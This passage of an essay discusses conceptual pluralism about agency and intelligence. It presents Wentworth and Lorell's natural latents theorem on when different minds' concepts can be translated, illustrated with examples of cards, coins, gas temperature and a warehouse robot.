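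Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a similar approach to agency. He observed that a spider moves its own legs when it walks across the floor, but not when a boy pulls them with strings. A spider can therefore act in a modest sense. In earlier work, he had tied being a person to the more demanding condition of caring about which of one's desires one acts on. An addict who wants the drug but also wants not to give in to that desire meets this condition. Researchers need the modest concept to study spiders and the demanding one to study addiction.

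Pluralism goes beyond tolerating different concepts if researchers also explain how those concepts are related. Rosenbloom does this for "intelligence" by sorting existing definitions into his three levels. He places Legg and Hutter's definition at the lowest level, immediate intelligence, with an added requirement of generality. He places "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" at the next level, cumulative intelligence. Each level includes the one below, so whatever is true of everything with immediate intelligence is also true of everything with cumulative intelligence, but not vice versa.

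Levine's formula for turning a goal distribution into a utility function is a more exact translation. It covers only goals about observations, and researchers who know this can tell which results they may carry over.

Pluralism has drawbacks, however. If ten research groups each have their own concept of an agent, they need 45 translations to connect every pair, but only ten if each group connects its concept to a common one. Some translations may be impossible, in which case the other groups might learn nothing from a result about one group's agents.

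Pluralism can also make bad theories harder to refute. Suppose someone claims that all agents have a model of their surroundings, and a critic points to a bacterium that finds food without one. The theorist can answer that the bacterium is an agent only in some other sense. To prevent this, researchers have to decide which concept a claim is about before they look at the difficult cases.

### Must different minds have translatable concepts?

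Pluralists can state a translation only if one exists. Levine asks whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that we cannot express. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when this cannot happen. The theorem concerns latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly.

Alice and Bob each have a model of two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂. The theorem assumes that:

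- they agree on how to divide what they observe into these two parts, and give the same probability to every combination of values;
- each model's latent, written Λ, explains the whole connection between the parts, so once we know Λ, learning one part tells us nothing more about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call the second condition mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning we can work it out from either part alone. The theorem is that Alice can be certain of calculating her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

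Suppose a machine puts one card in each of two envelopes. The cards are either both red or both blue, and each has an unrelated random number written on it. Alice's latent is the color, which is natural because either card reveals it and nothing else connects the cards. Bob may use a stranger latent, such as the color combined with the number on the first card. But his latent must contain the color, because it has to explain why the colors always match.

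Nothing weaker is enough. Bob could use either card as his latent, since each one explains the whole connection between them, so we must be able to work out Alice's latent from either card alone.

If the colors match only 90% of the time and the cards have no numbers, no exact natural latent exists, because neither card's color determines the other's. Alice might use the first card's color as her latent, and Bob the second's. They would make identical predictions, but learning Bob's latent would reduce our uncertainty about Alice's only from 1 bit to 0.47 bits on average.

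The theorem also has an approximate version, which matters because exact cases are rare. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether most flips were heads, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

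Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large portion of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed motions in distant portions are approximately independent. So if an alien physicist made the same predictions about those portions, and used latents that explained the connection between them, we could calculate the temperature from those latents.

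The theorem doesn't guarantee that minds will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system with limited capacity has an incentive to use it. They also cite evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the things a word might refer to. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and different networks often develop similar representations. But babies have human brains, and many of these networks learned from text and pictures that people made, so the evidence is weaker for minds that have less in common with ours.

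For a goal to be a natural latent, it would have to meet both conditions, redundancy and mediation. Let X₁ be what the warehouse robot does on Monday and X₂ what it does on Tuesday. In the first warehouse, neither day shows whether the robot is heading for the loading door or for a green door, so redundancy fails if these count as different goals. Mediation fails if a damaged wheel makes the robot drift left on both days, because its goal then doesn't explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. The natural latent, if there is one, may be a bundle of the robot's goals, abilities and faults, and a guarantee that we can translate the bundle wouldn't extend to the goal alone.

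The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. The tenant and the technician may make the same predictions about the thermostat on an ordinary day, but only the technician can predict what will happen if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The theorem therefore applies to them only where their predictions agree.

Even a perfect translation between two descriptions of a system's goals can leave a dispute about those goals unresolved. Anders Celsius originally set the boiling point of water at 0 and the freezing point at 100, so subtracting his readings from 100 converts them to the modern scale. We can translate just as easily between "the chess program wants to win and plays well" and "the chess program wants to lose and plays badly", but this doesn't help us decide which one to believe.
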